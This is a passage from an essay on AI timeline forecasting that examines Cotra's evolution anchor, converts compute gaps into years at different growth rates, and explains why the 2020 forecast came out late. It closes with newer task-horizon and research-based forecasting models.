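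Cotra makes a weaker claim than that someone could rerun evolution. In a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, Cotra considers it likely that researchers could train a transformative model "within a few years of trying", using 2020 architectures and algorithms, any amount of training data, and some amount of computation between that of one human lifetime and that of evolution. Cotra adds that anyone who finds this improbable won't find the forecasting model useful.

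This version avoids much of Lin's objection, because researchers could choose whatever search space seemed promising and change it when it failed. But it also loses the support evolution was supposed to provide, because the claim is now that clever people with enormous computing power would find a way. Evolution's total only sets the upper end of a range that spans seventeen orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had said that evidence for such confidence in researchers must come from outside the evolutionary argument, and here it comes mostly from the record of machine learning.

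### What fourteen orders of magnitude mean in years

Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, about fourteen orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. It is also about what the lifetime anchor requires before its final adjustment. So a forecaster who thinks researchers must redo evolution's search sees a gap of fourteen orders, and one who thinks they can skip it sees almost none. To turn the gap into years, the forecaster needs the yearly growth in effective compute:

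**years per order of magnitude = 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)**

At 3.6 times a year, which Cotra and Davidson expected, an order of magnitude takes 1.8 years. At 10.7 times, a more recent estimate, it takes just under one. Counting from the end of 2026:

| Researchers' saving over evolution | Orders of magnitude left | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 25 years (2052) | 14 years (2040) |
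| 5 orders | 9 | 16 years (2043) | 9 years (2035) |
| 10 orders | 4 | 7 years (2034) | 4 years (2030) |
| 14 orders | 0 | Now | Now |

Faster growth brings every date forward and makes the disagreement about evolution less important. The most optimistic and most pessimistic rows are 25 years apart at the slower growth rate and 14 years apart at the faster one.

The gap of fourteen orders of magnitude is measured in physical operations, but the evolution anchor assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since then, today's largest training runs are equivalent to 2020-style runs with almost three orders of magnitude more compute. The remaining gap of about eleven orders of magnitude would take 20 years to close at the slower rate and 11 at the faster.

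More seriously, neither rate could last long enough to close the largest gaps. The faster rate combines 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical computation with 3.0-fold yearly algorithmic progress. After 14 years, the largest training run would use roughly 60 million times as much physical computation as today's. If today's run cost $1 billion, the later one would cost more than $1,200 trillion, roughly ten times the world's yearly output, even if the price of computation halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. Anyone who accepts the evolution anchor should therefore expect advanced AI well after 2040. The table is more reliable for a gap of four orders of magnitude, which developers might close before they run out of money.

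Cotra's model allowed for a slowdown after 2025, with spending doubling only every two years and effective compute for the evolution anchor growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, growth of fourteen orders of magnitude would take 33 years, and the model's limits on spending, prices and algorithms would delay it further.

A forecast that spreads its weight over several hypotheses is much less sensitive to any one of them. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10 to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. If the other seven percentage points go to the remaining hypotheses in proportion, the median requirement falls by less than half an order of magnitude, which brings the forecast forward by less than a year at either rate. The chance of transformative AI before 2100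 rises from 78 to about 80 per cent. Hobbhahn's reason is sound, but the change is too small to explain why Cotra's forecast now looks late.

### Why the 2020 forecast came out late

Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's first review of it, *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky pointed out that the median was about thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. The resemblance was a reason to suspect Cotra's forecast, but it couldn't show which input was wrong.

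Alexander returned to the question in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By then most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022. Alexander attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress. His figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Davidson's version of the model with estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch had data for 2020 to 2025 and projections of what AI companies planned to do next.

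| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI, as Crox used it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest runs | About 2.8 times (implied by the other rows) | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

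Cotra started mainly from the 16-month halving time for AlexNet, which is equivalent to growth of 1.7 times a year, and then lowered the rate. About two-thirds of the algorithmic error therefore came from the source, and the rest came from Cotra's cautious adjustment. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, while frontier researchers were working on harder tasks that still allowed large gains.

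Davidson's model, which includes AI's contribution to AI research, had moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth figures into it, the median moved to 2030. Crox didn't change the estimate of evolution's computation; the thirteen-year change came from a better measurement of how fast companies were adding computation and researchers were improving algorithms. The new date agrees with current opinion, but that doesn't prove the corrected model is right, because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander can't tell whether Cotra's method worked or succeeded by luck.

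Alexander also finds that dropping the extreme anchors barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average. He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead of Cotra's 10^41, but the anchor has so little weight that the difference hardly matters. This insensitivity protects the forecast from errors in the evolution anchor, such as mistakes about worms, but it also means that evolution contributed almost nothing to the median date.

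Alexander's treatment of horizons is less convincing. He infers that the short-horizon hypothesis is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is how long it takes during training to find out whether a change helped, not how long a task the finished model can do. If a model trained mostly on quick feedback can work for a day, that is evidence that short-horizon training can produce more capable models than Cotra expected, which would favour one of the hypotheses that require less compute.

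Expressing uncertainty better might have limited the damage. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as the median in 2026. Hobbhahn had complained that it was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for the fall in computing prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. A range for algorithmic progress that reached 3.0 times a year would have shown that this input could move the forecast date by a decade or more.

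### What forecasters use now

Many of the best-known recent forecasts start from what AI systems can already do. In 2025 METR measured the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time, based on how long the tasks took skilled people. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can extend the trend to whatever length seems sufficient. Alexander reports that the AI Futures forecasting team guessed AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months.

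Starting from tasks of one working day, four doublings reach about three working weeks and six reach about three months. At seven months per doubling, four take 28 months and six take 42. This calculation uses no biological estimate, but the threshold is still a matter of judgement, and Alexander warns that METR's measure doesn't translate perfectly into real work.

The AI Futures model, published in 2025, adds equations for research. Effective compute determines how capable the AI is, and it grows as developers buy chips and improve their software. Software improvements depend on experiment compute, coding labour, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. As AI gets better at coding and choosing experiments, research speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from 2026, also models research directly. Epoch AI's GATE model still takes its training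 requirement from Cotra's older method.

These models therefore still rely on an assumption about research efficiency, but it compares researchers with their own past instead of with natural selection. In the simplest models the assumption is implicit, since the trend continues only if researchers keep finding improvements at about the usual rate. In the AI Futures model it is explicit, since the forecaster has to choose how much progress better research taste or more experiments will produce. Forecasters can check these choices against more than a decade of results, but they have no way to measure how many FLOP of natural selection a good idea replaces.

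The disadvantage is that the record contains only problems that researchers solved with the computation they had. If a remaining ability requires a much larger search, forecasters cannot tell from the trend until progress slows. Cotra's evolution anchor allowed for that case, but its compute estimate was too uncertain to predict when the slowdown would end.
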